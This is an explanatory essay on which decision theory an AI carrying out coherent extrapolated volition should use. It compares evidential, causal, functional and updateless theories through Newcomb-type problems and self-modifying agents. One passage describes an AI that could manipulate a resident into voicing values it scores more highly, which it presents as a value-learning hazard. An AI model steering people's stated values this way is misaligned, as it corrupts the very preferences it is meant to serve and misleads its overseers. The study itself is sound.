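# Decision theory for an AI that learns and extrapolates human values

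## What extrapolated volition is and where a decision theory enters it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very capable AI should aim at. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish to be, and it would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A decision theory is a rule for choosing an option given one's beliefs and values. An AI that carries out CEV needs such a rule for its own actions. It also has to work out what people want, partly from the choices they make using their own decision rules.

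### The proposal

The idea of extrapolated volition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him.

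For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky describes volition as what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. Knowing more covers the case of Fred's box. Thinking faster covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes but would see a much simpler way given another week. The third condition applies if Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact Fred simply hates him and would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Growing up together matters because people form their values in company, so a model of what they would come to want has to include their effect on one another.

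The extrapolation procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic", starts from people as they are and computes what they would want under these better conditions. He gives no algorithm for it.

"Coherent" limits what the AI may act on, and doesn't guarantee that anyone's extrapolated wishes will be consistent. In LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep options open where a person's reflection could go several ways. The 2004 essay proposes three rough measures for finding those parts. Spread is unpredictability in what someone would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in a person who would turn down a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh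 a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these weighing rules within two days. He reasoned that if the starting procedure forces people to compromise, they may never manage to vote the compromise out. He wanted the starting procedure to do little more than determine what people would put in its place, which might be a different procedure or no such AI at all. If humanity's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, he thought the AI should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

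Yudkowsky has since narrowed the proposal a good deal. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, presents CEV as something to attempt only with extreme confidence in one's ability to align an AI on a complicated target. It says a project's first AI should carry out some limited task, and that CEV might suit the second. The reasons are practical ones. CEV is an open-ended mission, it refers back to itself, and even phrases like "know more" are hard to define without already having values to draw on. In a 2023 note on the entry, Yudkowsky wrote that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

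### Learning what to value

Nobody can write out human values in full, so an AI aiming at CEV would have to learn much of its own goal. Its designers would also have to make it pursue what it learns, because intelligence alone doesn't ensure that. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that people know sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its makers meant and have no inclination to do it.

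Value learning is the attempt to design such a system: an AI that starts out uncertain about what it should value and reduces the uncertainty with evidence about people. LessWrong's *Value learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 described an agent that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is according to some set of values, and a utility function assigns one to every outcome. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one expects something. With these, a simple value learner scores an act *a*, after evidence *e*, as follows:

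EU(a) = Σᵥ P(v | e) × [ Σₒ P(o | a, e) × Uᵥ(o) ]

Each *v* is a value hypothesis, a candidate account of what people value, and each *o* is a possible outcome. The bracket gives the act's average utility if *v* is correct, weighting each outcome by its probability. The outer sum averages this over the value hypotheses to give the act's expected utility. The AI takes the act with the highest expected utility.

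Suppose a town asks an AI to turn an empty lot into a park for two residents, Ruth and Omar. Omar wants a football pitch on the lower half. He doesn't know that the lower half floods every winter; if he did, he would ask for the upper half, so his volition puts the pitch there. Ruth is harder to read. She has only said that she would like somewhere nice to sit, and the AI has two hypotheses about what she would want on reflection: quiet, or wildlife. The lower half has room for a willow grove or a pond, and the pond would draw children and dogs. On a scale where leaving the lot empty is worth 0, the utilities are these:

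| | If Ruth values quiet | If Ruth values wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Willow grove | 10 | 2 |
| Pond | 4 | 9 |

Before watching Ruth, the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to quiet and 0.4 to wildlife. These are its prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence. Under this prior, the grove scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the pond scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, so the grove is the better choice.

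Then the AI learns that Ruth spends her Sunday mornings watching birds at a reservoir beside a motorway. It gives this a probability of 0.6 if she values wildlife and 0.1 if she values quiet. The AI then updates, which means it revises its probabilities in light of the evidence. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Wildlife gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and quiet gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The grove now scores 3.6 and the pond 8.0.

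The AI could also have chosen a policy beforehand, meaning a plan that gives an action for every possible observation. One such policy is to build the pond if Ruth goes to the reservoir and plant the grove if she doesn't. Under the prior, this policy has an expected utility of 8.12, compared with 6.8 for planting the grove whatever happens. The difference is the value of the observation. Here the best policy leads to the same acts as updating first and then choosing. In some problems it doesn't, and decision theories disagree about those.

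### Five places for a decision rule

This scheme involves a decision rule when the AI chooses its own actions, approves a successor, learns values, or models how people choose, and when the extrapolated people deal with one another or with outside agents.

The AI's own choices depend on P(o | a, e), the probability of an outcome given an act, which is harder to define than it looks. A deterministic program will take exactly one action. To score the others, it has to imagine a world in which it acts differently, and Soares and Fallenstein stress that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to construct that world. Suppose the pond in the park needs water plants, and without them it becomes a stagnant hole worth −2. The only nursery stocks up weeks ahead, using a forecast of the AI's order that is right nine times out of ten. Willows are always available. Before deciding, the AI thinks it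 equally likely that the water plants are in stock or not.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. The order cannot change what is already in the nursery, so the chance of plants stays at 0.5 and the pond scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3.0, less than the grove's 3.6. Evidential decision theory treats the order as evidence about the forecast. The chance of plants rises to 0.9, the pond scores 7.0, and the AI digs a pond. Both calculations use the same values for Ruth and the same facts about the nursery.

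The park will outlast the software that designed it, so at some point the AI will want to hand the work to an improved version of itself. It cannot check this successor by predicting everything it would do, because an AI able to do that would already be as clever as the successor. It has to judge by general features, including how the successor makes decisions. If the successor orders from the nursery in a different way, the current version's decision theory determines whether it judges this a fault or an improvement. CEV depends on this kind of judgement more than most designs do, because Yudkowsky wants the procedure to be able to rewrite or replace itself.

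Learning that Ruth loves birds changes the AI's aims, whereas learning where the lot floods does not. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that updates its values as selecting its future values, and the agent may have a stake in which ones it selects. Suppose the AI can either ask Ruth an open question or take her to see a willow grove on a lovely still evening, after which she will probably say that she wants quiet. Satisfying a wish for quiet scores 10, and satisfying a wish for wildlife scores only 9. It is then unclear whether the outing counts as finding out what Ruth values or as a way to get a better score.

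The answer depends on whether the AI rates the outing by the utility function it has now or the one it will have afterwards. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, explains Dewey's rule with the example of a sandwich-delivery drone, which must rate its actions by the utility function it will have after acting. The post argues that this rule, though it may seem risky, does not let the drone rewrite its goal by tampering with itself, because the drone's probabilities, fixed for every possible history, already determine which observations may change the utility function.

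We can infer people's values from their choices only if we have some idea of how they choose. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives an everyday example in which a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you have a model of your friend's mind and decision process and can imagine what your friend would choose with better information. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers goals from behaviour, assumes that the person is maximising some reward, but this doesn't specify the rule they use to choose. Suppose a town polled 3,000 residents about its football pitch and Omar stayed at home. If he considers only what his own vote would cause, one vote in 3,000 is hardly worth casting, so his absence is weak evidence of how much he wants the pitch. If he treats his own turnout as a sign of whether people like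 him will turn out, voting would have seemed well worth it, so his absence suggests that he doesn't care much.

Ruth and Omar also have to get along. The pitch has moved to the dry half and the pond can have the wet one, but floodlights would disturb the birds. Ruth might accept lights until nine if Omar gave up Sunday-morning matches, and how much each concedes depends on what each expects of the other. CEV is supposed to extrapolate such dealings too. If the improved Ruth and the improved Omar reason in much the same way, their situation is close to a case Soares and Fallenstein discuss, in which a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copies will make the same move, but neither can affect the other, so by standard causal reasoning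 each should defect. It is less clear what to say when the other program makes the same move only 98% of the time.

Similar questions arise with outsiders. For example, an AI that runs the sluice upstream may decide how much water to let through by predicting how much the park will take. A human check on the AI can have a similar effect. Arbital describes a design in which extrapolated versions of the project's contributors get a yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. If an extrapolated person worries about that vote, the procedure deletes the worry. Otherwise the mere prospect of a check could change what the extrapolated people ask for. The entry attributes this effect to updateless decision theory, which follows the policy that looks best from an agent's starting beliefs.

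People working on CEV treated the choice of decision rule as a separate problem fairly early. A list of resources for CEV research, which LessWrong dates to 7 May 2011, had a separate entry for reflective decision theory alongside human motivation, extrapolation, metaethics, and building and preserving a utility function. The stated reason was that existing decision theories had little to offer on software that decides to modify how it makes decisions. However, the researcher Paul Christiano thought that decision theory need not be sorted out before anyone builds human-level AI, according to *Superintelligence 25*, notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

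## Four decision theories and the cases that separate them

To score an act, a value learner needs P(o | a, e), the probability of each outcome given the act and the evidence. Under evidential, causal, functional and updateless decision theory, an agent should maximise expected utility. The four theories differ in how the agent should calculate P(o | a, e), and so in what it should imagine when it considers an act.

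### The four rules

In the formulas below, *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed, U is utility, and E[ ] is an expected value. The vertical bar means "given".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act with the highest

E[U | a, x]

An EDT agent evaluates an act *a* by asking how well it would expect things to go if it learned that it had done *a* after observing *x*. It treats its own act as evidence, which can change its beliefs about anything the act is evidence for, including events that are already over.

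Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the highest

E[U | do(a), x]

The *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The agent represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate *a*, it cuts the arrows leading into its act, sets the act to *a*, and recalculates only what lies downstream. This tells the agent how well things would go if it made *a* happen and nothing changed except what *a* causes. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), CDT is now the standard theory among academics, and versions of it appear in statistics, economics and game theory.

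Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, kept the intervention but moved it. Functional decision theory (FDT) picks the act with the highest

E[U | do(f(x) = a)]

Here *f* is the agent's decision procedure, regarded as a mathematical function that takes an observation *x* and returns an act *a*. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. In the same way, an exact copy of the agent will return the same answer as the agent, and so will a good enough model of it in someone's head. An FDT agent therefore considers how well things would go if *f* returned *a* for *x* wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. It ignores coincidental similarities, such as both calculators being pink, because repainting one wouldn't change the colour of the other.

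Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, scores whole policies. It picks the policy π with the highest

E[U | π], calculated from the prior

This formula does not contain *x*. The agent finds the plan that looked best before it had observed anything, then does what that plan prescribes for its current situation.

FDT can give the pond the same score as EDT or CDT, depending on how the nursery that stocks plants for the park forecasts the order. If the nursery runs a copy of the AI's planning software, the forecast depends on *f*, and the pond scores 7.0, as under EDT. If the nursery uses last year's rainfall, which happens to correlate with what towns order, the chance of finding water plants stays at 0.5 and the pond scores 3.0, as under CDT.

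### Two disagreements, six theories

These formulas mix up two disagreements, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes. A mechanised causal graph has the usual nodes for events, such as the agent's decision, and an extra node for the mechanism behind each event. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's policy. When someone predicts the agent by studying how it decides, the graph has a path from the agent's policy to the prediction, but no arrow from the decision to the prediction.

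One disagreement is over how an agent should imagine making a choice. An evidential agent conditions on its choice as it would on any other fact. A causal agent intervenes on its choice in a graph of physical causes. A functional agent also intervenes, but its graph includes logical links, such as the link between its own policy and that of an exact copy.

The other disagreement is between updateful and updateless theories. An updateful agent conditions on what it has observed and chooses an act. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which assigns an act to each possible observation, without conditioning on what it has observed. It then uses the observation to look up which act to take.

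Combining three ways of imagining a choice with two ways of handling observations gives six theories. EDT and CDT are updateful in their usual forms, while FDT and UDT are updateless. Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think its intended notion of dependence matches FDT's.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing policies. An agent that chooses among policies can pick the policy of acting on its updated beliefs whenever that policy is best, but an agent that always updates first cannot imitate every policy. The agent that chooses policies therefore never does worse, judged from the starting beliefs. The argument depends on the starting beliefs being the right place to judge from, which critics of updatelessness dispute.

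### Newcomb's problem

A predictor examines you and sets up two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. The predictor put $1,000,000 in it if she expected you to take only box B, and nothing if she expected you to take both. She has been right 99% of the time, and she has already left. Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969.

An EDT agent conditions on each choice:

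Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that box B is full with some probability *p*, which nothing it does now can alter. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so CDT agents usually find box B empty and average $11,000. An FDT agent gets the same two figures as the EDT agent, but by different reasoning. The predictor's model of the agent computes *f*, so imagining a different output of *f* means imagining a different prediction.

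The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these sums, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Now make both boxes transparent, and let the predictor fill box B only if she expects you to leave box A behind on seeing that box B is full. Suppose you do see a full box B. An EDT agent now takes both boxes, like a CDT agent, because it can see the million and its choice is no longer evidence about anything. Agents like that will rarely see a full box. They average $11,000. An updateless agent takes box B alone, and averages $990,010. (The extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which it finds box B empty and takes the $1,000.)

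The smoking lesion problem favors CDT over EDT, unlike the opaque version of Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent refrains from smoking, giving up $1,000 without lowering its risk of cancer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference in statistical terms. EDT compares people who smoke with people who don't, while CDT compares what would happen if everyone smoked with what would happen if nobody did. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, because the lesion causes cancer without predicting anyone's decisions.

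However, even Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem badly confused. An EDT agent that noticed its own craving would already have the evidence, and smoking would add none. They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. The figures here come from *UDT1.01*, a post on the Alignment Forum. There is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. An honest and near-perfect predictor writes to you only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will respond by sending her $100. When the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But if you include the cases where no letter arrives, people who would pay lose $199 on average, while people who would refuse lose $100. CDT and FDT agents refuse. So does an updateless EDT agent, because it compares the two averages.

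### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a program plays against its own copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to its copy cooperating and holds *p* fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. The agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An EDT agent takes its own cooperation as proof that the copy cooperates, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An FDT agent makes the same comparison because both programs run the same *f*.

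The updateless version of CDT, which chooses policies, also defects in the copy dilemma, because in a graph of physical causes, changing one program's policy leaves the other's unchanged. This case separates the two axes most clearly, since the choice here depends on whether the agent recognises a link that isn't causal, while the choice in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes depends on whether the agent updates.

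If the other program makes the same move only 98% of the time, an EDT agent still cooperates, because its expected payoff is 1.96 if it cooperates and 1.04 if it defects. It would cooperate at any match rate above 75%. An FDT agent also has to know why the moves match. If the other program runs *f* and then reverses the answer 2% of the time, the calculation is the same as for EDT. But if it runs quite different code that happens to agree with *f* on most problems, nobody has a general method for working out how its move would change if the output of *f* changed.

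MacDermott and colleagues point out that an AI, unlike a person, may often meet exact copies of itself, because anyone with access to its code or weights can duplicate or inspect it.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an updateless agent gives up $1,000 but receives $1 million. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, an updateless agent that is asked to pay does so and gets nothing in return. I use the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025).

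A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she works out whether you would have paid on heads, and gives you $100 if so. She explains all this and tells you that the coin has landed heads.

An updateful agent compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses. That goes for EDT and CDT alike. An updateless agent compares the policies as they looked before the toss:

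Pay on heads: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

Refuse on heads: $0

It pays the $10, even though it now knows it will never get the $100. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising total welfare across your possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100.

The table shows what each agent does and what it gets on average, calculated before anyone knows how the coin or the prediction will turn out.

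| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb with transparent boxes, on seeing box B full | Dilemma against a copy | Counterfactual mugging, on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box: $990,000 | both boxes: $11,000 | cooperate: 2 | refuse: $0 |
| CDT | both boxes: $11,000 | both boxes: $11,000 | defect: 1 | refuse: $0 |
| Updateless CDT | one box: $990,000 | one box: $990,010 | defect: 1 | pay: $45 |
| FDT | one box: $990,000 | one box: $990,010 | cooperate: 2 | pay: $45 |
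| UDT | one box: $990,000 | one box: $990,010 | cooperate: 2 | pay: $45 |

### Choosing one act at a time or a whole policy

Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, differed slightly from the formula above. A UDT 1.0 agent uses its prior, but it picks only the act for its current observation. Dai had assumed that good individual choices would together form the best policy, but then found a counterexample. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formally sets out both UDT 1.0 and the later version.

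Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that you ask to press a red or green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these terms throughout.

Pressing green in both rounds is best, but a UDT 1.0 agent can press red in both and end up with $5. Suppose it assigns probability *q* to pressing green in the other round. Green is then worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below one third. This can happen in both rounds, with each choice sensible given what the agent expects of the other. The problem arises because the agent is told which round it is in, which makes the two rounds different observations. If they looked identical, a single choice would cover both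 and the agent would press green.

Dai's fix, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy at once. Of the four possible policies, choosing green twice earns $10, choosing red twice earns $5, and the two that mix colors earn nothing. The agent therefore chooses green in both rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies, although the formula in their paper is for choosing a single act.

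The drawback is that there are far too many policies to check. An agent that makes one of two observations at each of ten steps can face about 1,000 different histories. With two acts available each time, it has about 2^1000 policies. As *UDT1.01* explains, the agent would also have to foresee every eventuality at the start, when it knows least. An AI could only approximate UDT 1.1, and an approximation that makes decisions piece by piece may run into the button problem again.

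### Whether earning more makes a choice rational

FDT and UDT earn at least as much as every other rule in every column of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the main argument for FDT. They write that everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

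Causal theorists accept that people who take only box B earn more, but deny that this makes the choice rational, because irrational choices can be rewarded. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls this standard lore. His post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* spells out the principle behind taking both boxes, which is never to pick an option that you know will leave you worse off than another one you could name. Whatever is in box B, people who leave box A behind are $1,000 worse off than they could have been. On the causal view, they get rich because the predictor rewards that mistake.

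Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. For example, someone might pay a million dollars to anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. But that would reward people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for what they choose, and anybody can choose one box. In Schwarz's principle, "worse off" means worse off with the contents of box B held fixed, which is how a CDT agent imagines the alternative. If the contents vary with the choice, as an FDT agent imagines, taking both boxes is the mistake. So we can't use the principle to decide between the theories without assuming one of them.

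Schwarz makes the same complaint about "winning". If you see two full boxes, you get $1,001,000 by following CDT and $1,000,000 by following FDT. Or suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know that nothing like this will happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. FDT agents do better only if one counts which situations they get into as well as how they do in them.

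One reply is that you may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. A blackmailer who predicts people well has to model them facing the demand, and the model would reason just as you do now. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless agent as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really seeing a threat or was only part of that prediction. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses the same idea to defend CDT. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulated person is conscious, you can't know whether you are the real participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so a CDT agent takes one box. Neal thinks it is plainly rational to take both boxes when a less accurate predictor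 relies on statistical patterns, and to defect in ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. His argument brings CDT closer to FDT where prediction works by simulation, but it depends on a contested view of consciousness and on the simulated person caring about what the real one receives.

Schwarz grants that an engineer could reasonably ask which rule would serve an agent best over its lifetime. Someone designing an AI to carry out CEV is in a similar position, because they must choose a rule without knowing what situations the AI will face. But Schwarz doubts that FDT would always be the best choice. For instance, someone might set out to punish FDT agents. An engineer can also change what an agent wants instead of how it decides. If each program in the copy dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating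 is then better whatever the copy does, so even a CDT agent cooperates.

This suggestion is somewhat convincing for CEV. Two copies of an AI that both want what humanity would want already agree about which outcomes are better, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. They could still both press red in the button problem, and sharing values with a copy doesn't change what a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem or the coin toss.

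Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells you to have children and be miserable, even though you have already been born. A commenter objected that the story is incoherent if every ancestor reasons identically, because the first of them would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he meant only a probable link between father and child, and on that reading the story is coherent.

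Decision theory alone cannot settle how much weight earnings deserve. DiGiovanni and Clifton, two AI safety researchers writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguish four things that "winning" might mean. It might mean avoiding plans that are certain to leave you worse off, but very different ways of deciding pass that test. It might mean doing well in the long run, but the proofs of that assume endless chances to try again, and some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent. It might mean having a good record so far, but that matters only if there is reason to expect the future to work in the same way. Or it might mean giving the answer that seems right in a case like the termite letter, but that is an intuition about the case, not a measure of performance. They conclude that the choice must rest partly on principles that people accept for their own sake. Earnings can still count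 in FDT's favour once someone has defended a view about which earnings matter, but not before.

Sjölander complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes comparing the results we would get by imposing each theory on a whole population, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, in which agents maximise their own estimate of how they personally would fare under each act. Stating the measure lets people check the ranking, but a causal theorist, who cares about the choice in front of one person, can still reject the measure.

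Yudkowsky and Soares also propose that a correct theory should endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would prefer to decide differently in future. Some causal theorists accept this and don't consider it irrational.

### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

FDT has a more technical problem. If *f* returns "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate "both boxes", the agent must imagine a mathematical falsehood and work out what else would be different. Philosophers call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid defining these counterfactuals by assuming that the agent already has a graph of the logical links. They say that working out how to obtain the graph is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

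Schwarz doubts that it has a solution. In ordinary logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, so the false statement that FDT recommends both boxes implies both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. It is also unclear whether *f*, if it gave a different answer in Newcomb's problem, would still give the same answers in every other problem. If not, an agent might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of what the corresponding change would do in another problem.

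MacDermott and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of the evidence each agent could learn from. An EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching how similar agents fare, and a CDT agent can learn from an experiment that assigns acts at random. But nobody can say, even in principle, what an FDT agent should observe to learn how the world would be if its decision procedure had a different output.

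Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason this way all the time. Mathematicians think usefully about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true, and most of us have some idea of how our choices bear on what others predict about us. This is a fair reason to expect usable rules of thumb, but it is less reassuring about an AI that might apply a rule far outside the cases where people's intuitions agree.

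Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that does without the graph. It searches for proofs of statements like "if the program returns this policy, the payoff is 3", starting with the highest payoff. This can go wrong when it evaluates a program that always returns Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The search can prove that the program never returns Medium. From this it can prove that if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3, so it may name Medium as the best choice. When the procedure evaluates itself, it avoids this error and picks the best policy whose outcome it can prove, but it still has no good way of handling chance.

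MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only statistical knowledge about policies and their results, and it seems to differ from FDT only on questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. But it may bring back an old weakness of EDT. Suppose an agent must take either $1 or $100 and is almost certain that it will take the $1 unless a cosmic ray disrupts its reasoning. Taking the $100 would then be evidence of damage that costs $1,000 to check, so the agent takes the $1, which confirms its expectation.

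## What a self-improving AI does with the decision theory it starts with

Soares and Fallenstein reject the hope that the dispute between these theories can be left to the AI. The hope is that a clever enough system would notice that its way of choosing loses it money, and would fix the fault. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself does fix part of the fault, but it has a reason to keep the rest.

The argument depends on reflective stability. A property of an AI is reflectively stable if the AI would not choose to remove it, even when free to rewrite itself. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees the killings and judges them by his current values. An AI that wanted only paperclips would refuse to stop wanting them for the same reason. CDT is not reflectively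 stable.

### Why a CDT agent stops using CDT

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is due at 7:30. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* points out that at 7:00 a CDT agent would pay $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. The threat would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill box B. At 8:00, with the predictor gone, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. It wants money just as much at both times, but by 8:00 its choice can no longer affect what is in box B.

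The AI would need fewer resources to rewrite itself than to hire the assistant. Soares and Fallenstein work through a four-step case with the same payoffs as their earlier dilemma, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself.

1. At t = 1, a CDT agent may rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2, someone copies it.
3. At t = 3, the agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. At t = 4, they play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

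At t = 1 the copy doesn't exist yet, and it will inherit whatever program the agent has when the copy is made. The agent gets 2 if it turns itself into a cooperator, because both will then cooperate, and 1 if it leaves itself alone, because both will defect. An agent that follows CDT at t = 1 will therefore choose to stop using it.

Suppose the agent missed that chance. At t = 3 the copy is a separate machine whose move the agent cannot affect, so remaining a defector looks better by 1, as in the ordinary copy dilemma. The agent and its copy both stay as they are, and each gets 1.

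Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of imagining alternatives. A CDT agent's preferences stay the same between t = 1 and t = 3, but its target drifts, because more of the world is now in the past and so counts as fixed. An agent that foresees this drift will want to prevent it. When it can rewrite itself at time *t*, it therefore looks for the policy π with the highest

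E[U | do(program at t = π)], calculated from its beliefs at t

The CDT agent then installs a program that follows the policy π from that point on. The result is son-of-CDT, the decision rule that a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself.

Son-of-CDT resembles UDT in that it follows a whole policy and does not reconsider when it sees a full box or a threat. But it follows the policy that looked best at time *t*, in a calculation where the *do* operator still cuts every arrow leading into the rewrite. That calculation therefore holds fixed anything that had happened by *t*, including any scan of the agent and any copy made from that scan. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT recommends that an agent abandon CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way.

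### Why it does not arrive at FDT

In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7:00 and will face Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor at 9:00. The predictor scans it either at 6:00, before the rewrite, or at 8:00, after it. Let *p* be the agent's probability, at 7:00, that a 6:00 scan will lead to a full box B.

| | Scan at 8:00 | Scan at 6:00 |
|---|---|---|
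| Value, as calculated at 7:00, of a program that takes box B alone | $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Value, as calculated at 7:00, of a program that takes both boxes | $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Program the agent installs | one box | both boxes |
| What it receives at 9:00 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor who scans at 6:00 knows as much as the one who scans at 8:00, because she can read the old program, work out how it will rewrite itself, and so predict exactly what the new program will do. She leaves box B empty because she sees that the agent will write in an exception for her.

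Son-of-CDT treats copies the same way. It cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7:00 and defects against one made at 6:00, even though the earlier clone also rewrites itself at 7:00 and ends up with an identical program.

The agent installs FDT with an exception for scans made before 7:00. By its own calculation, the exception cannot change the chance that an early scan led to a full box, and it adds $1,000 whenever a predictor that used such a scan turns up. The agent therefore prefers this successor to plain FDT, even though plain FDT would collect the million from both predictors.

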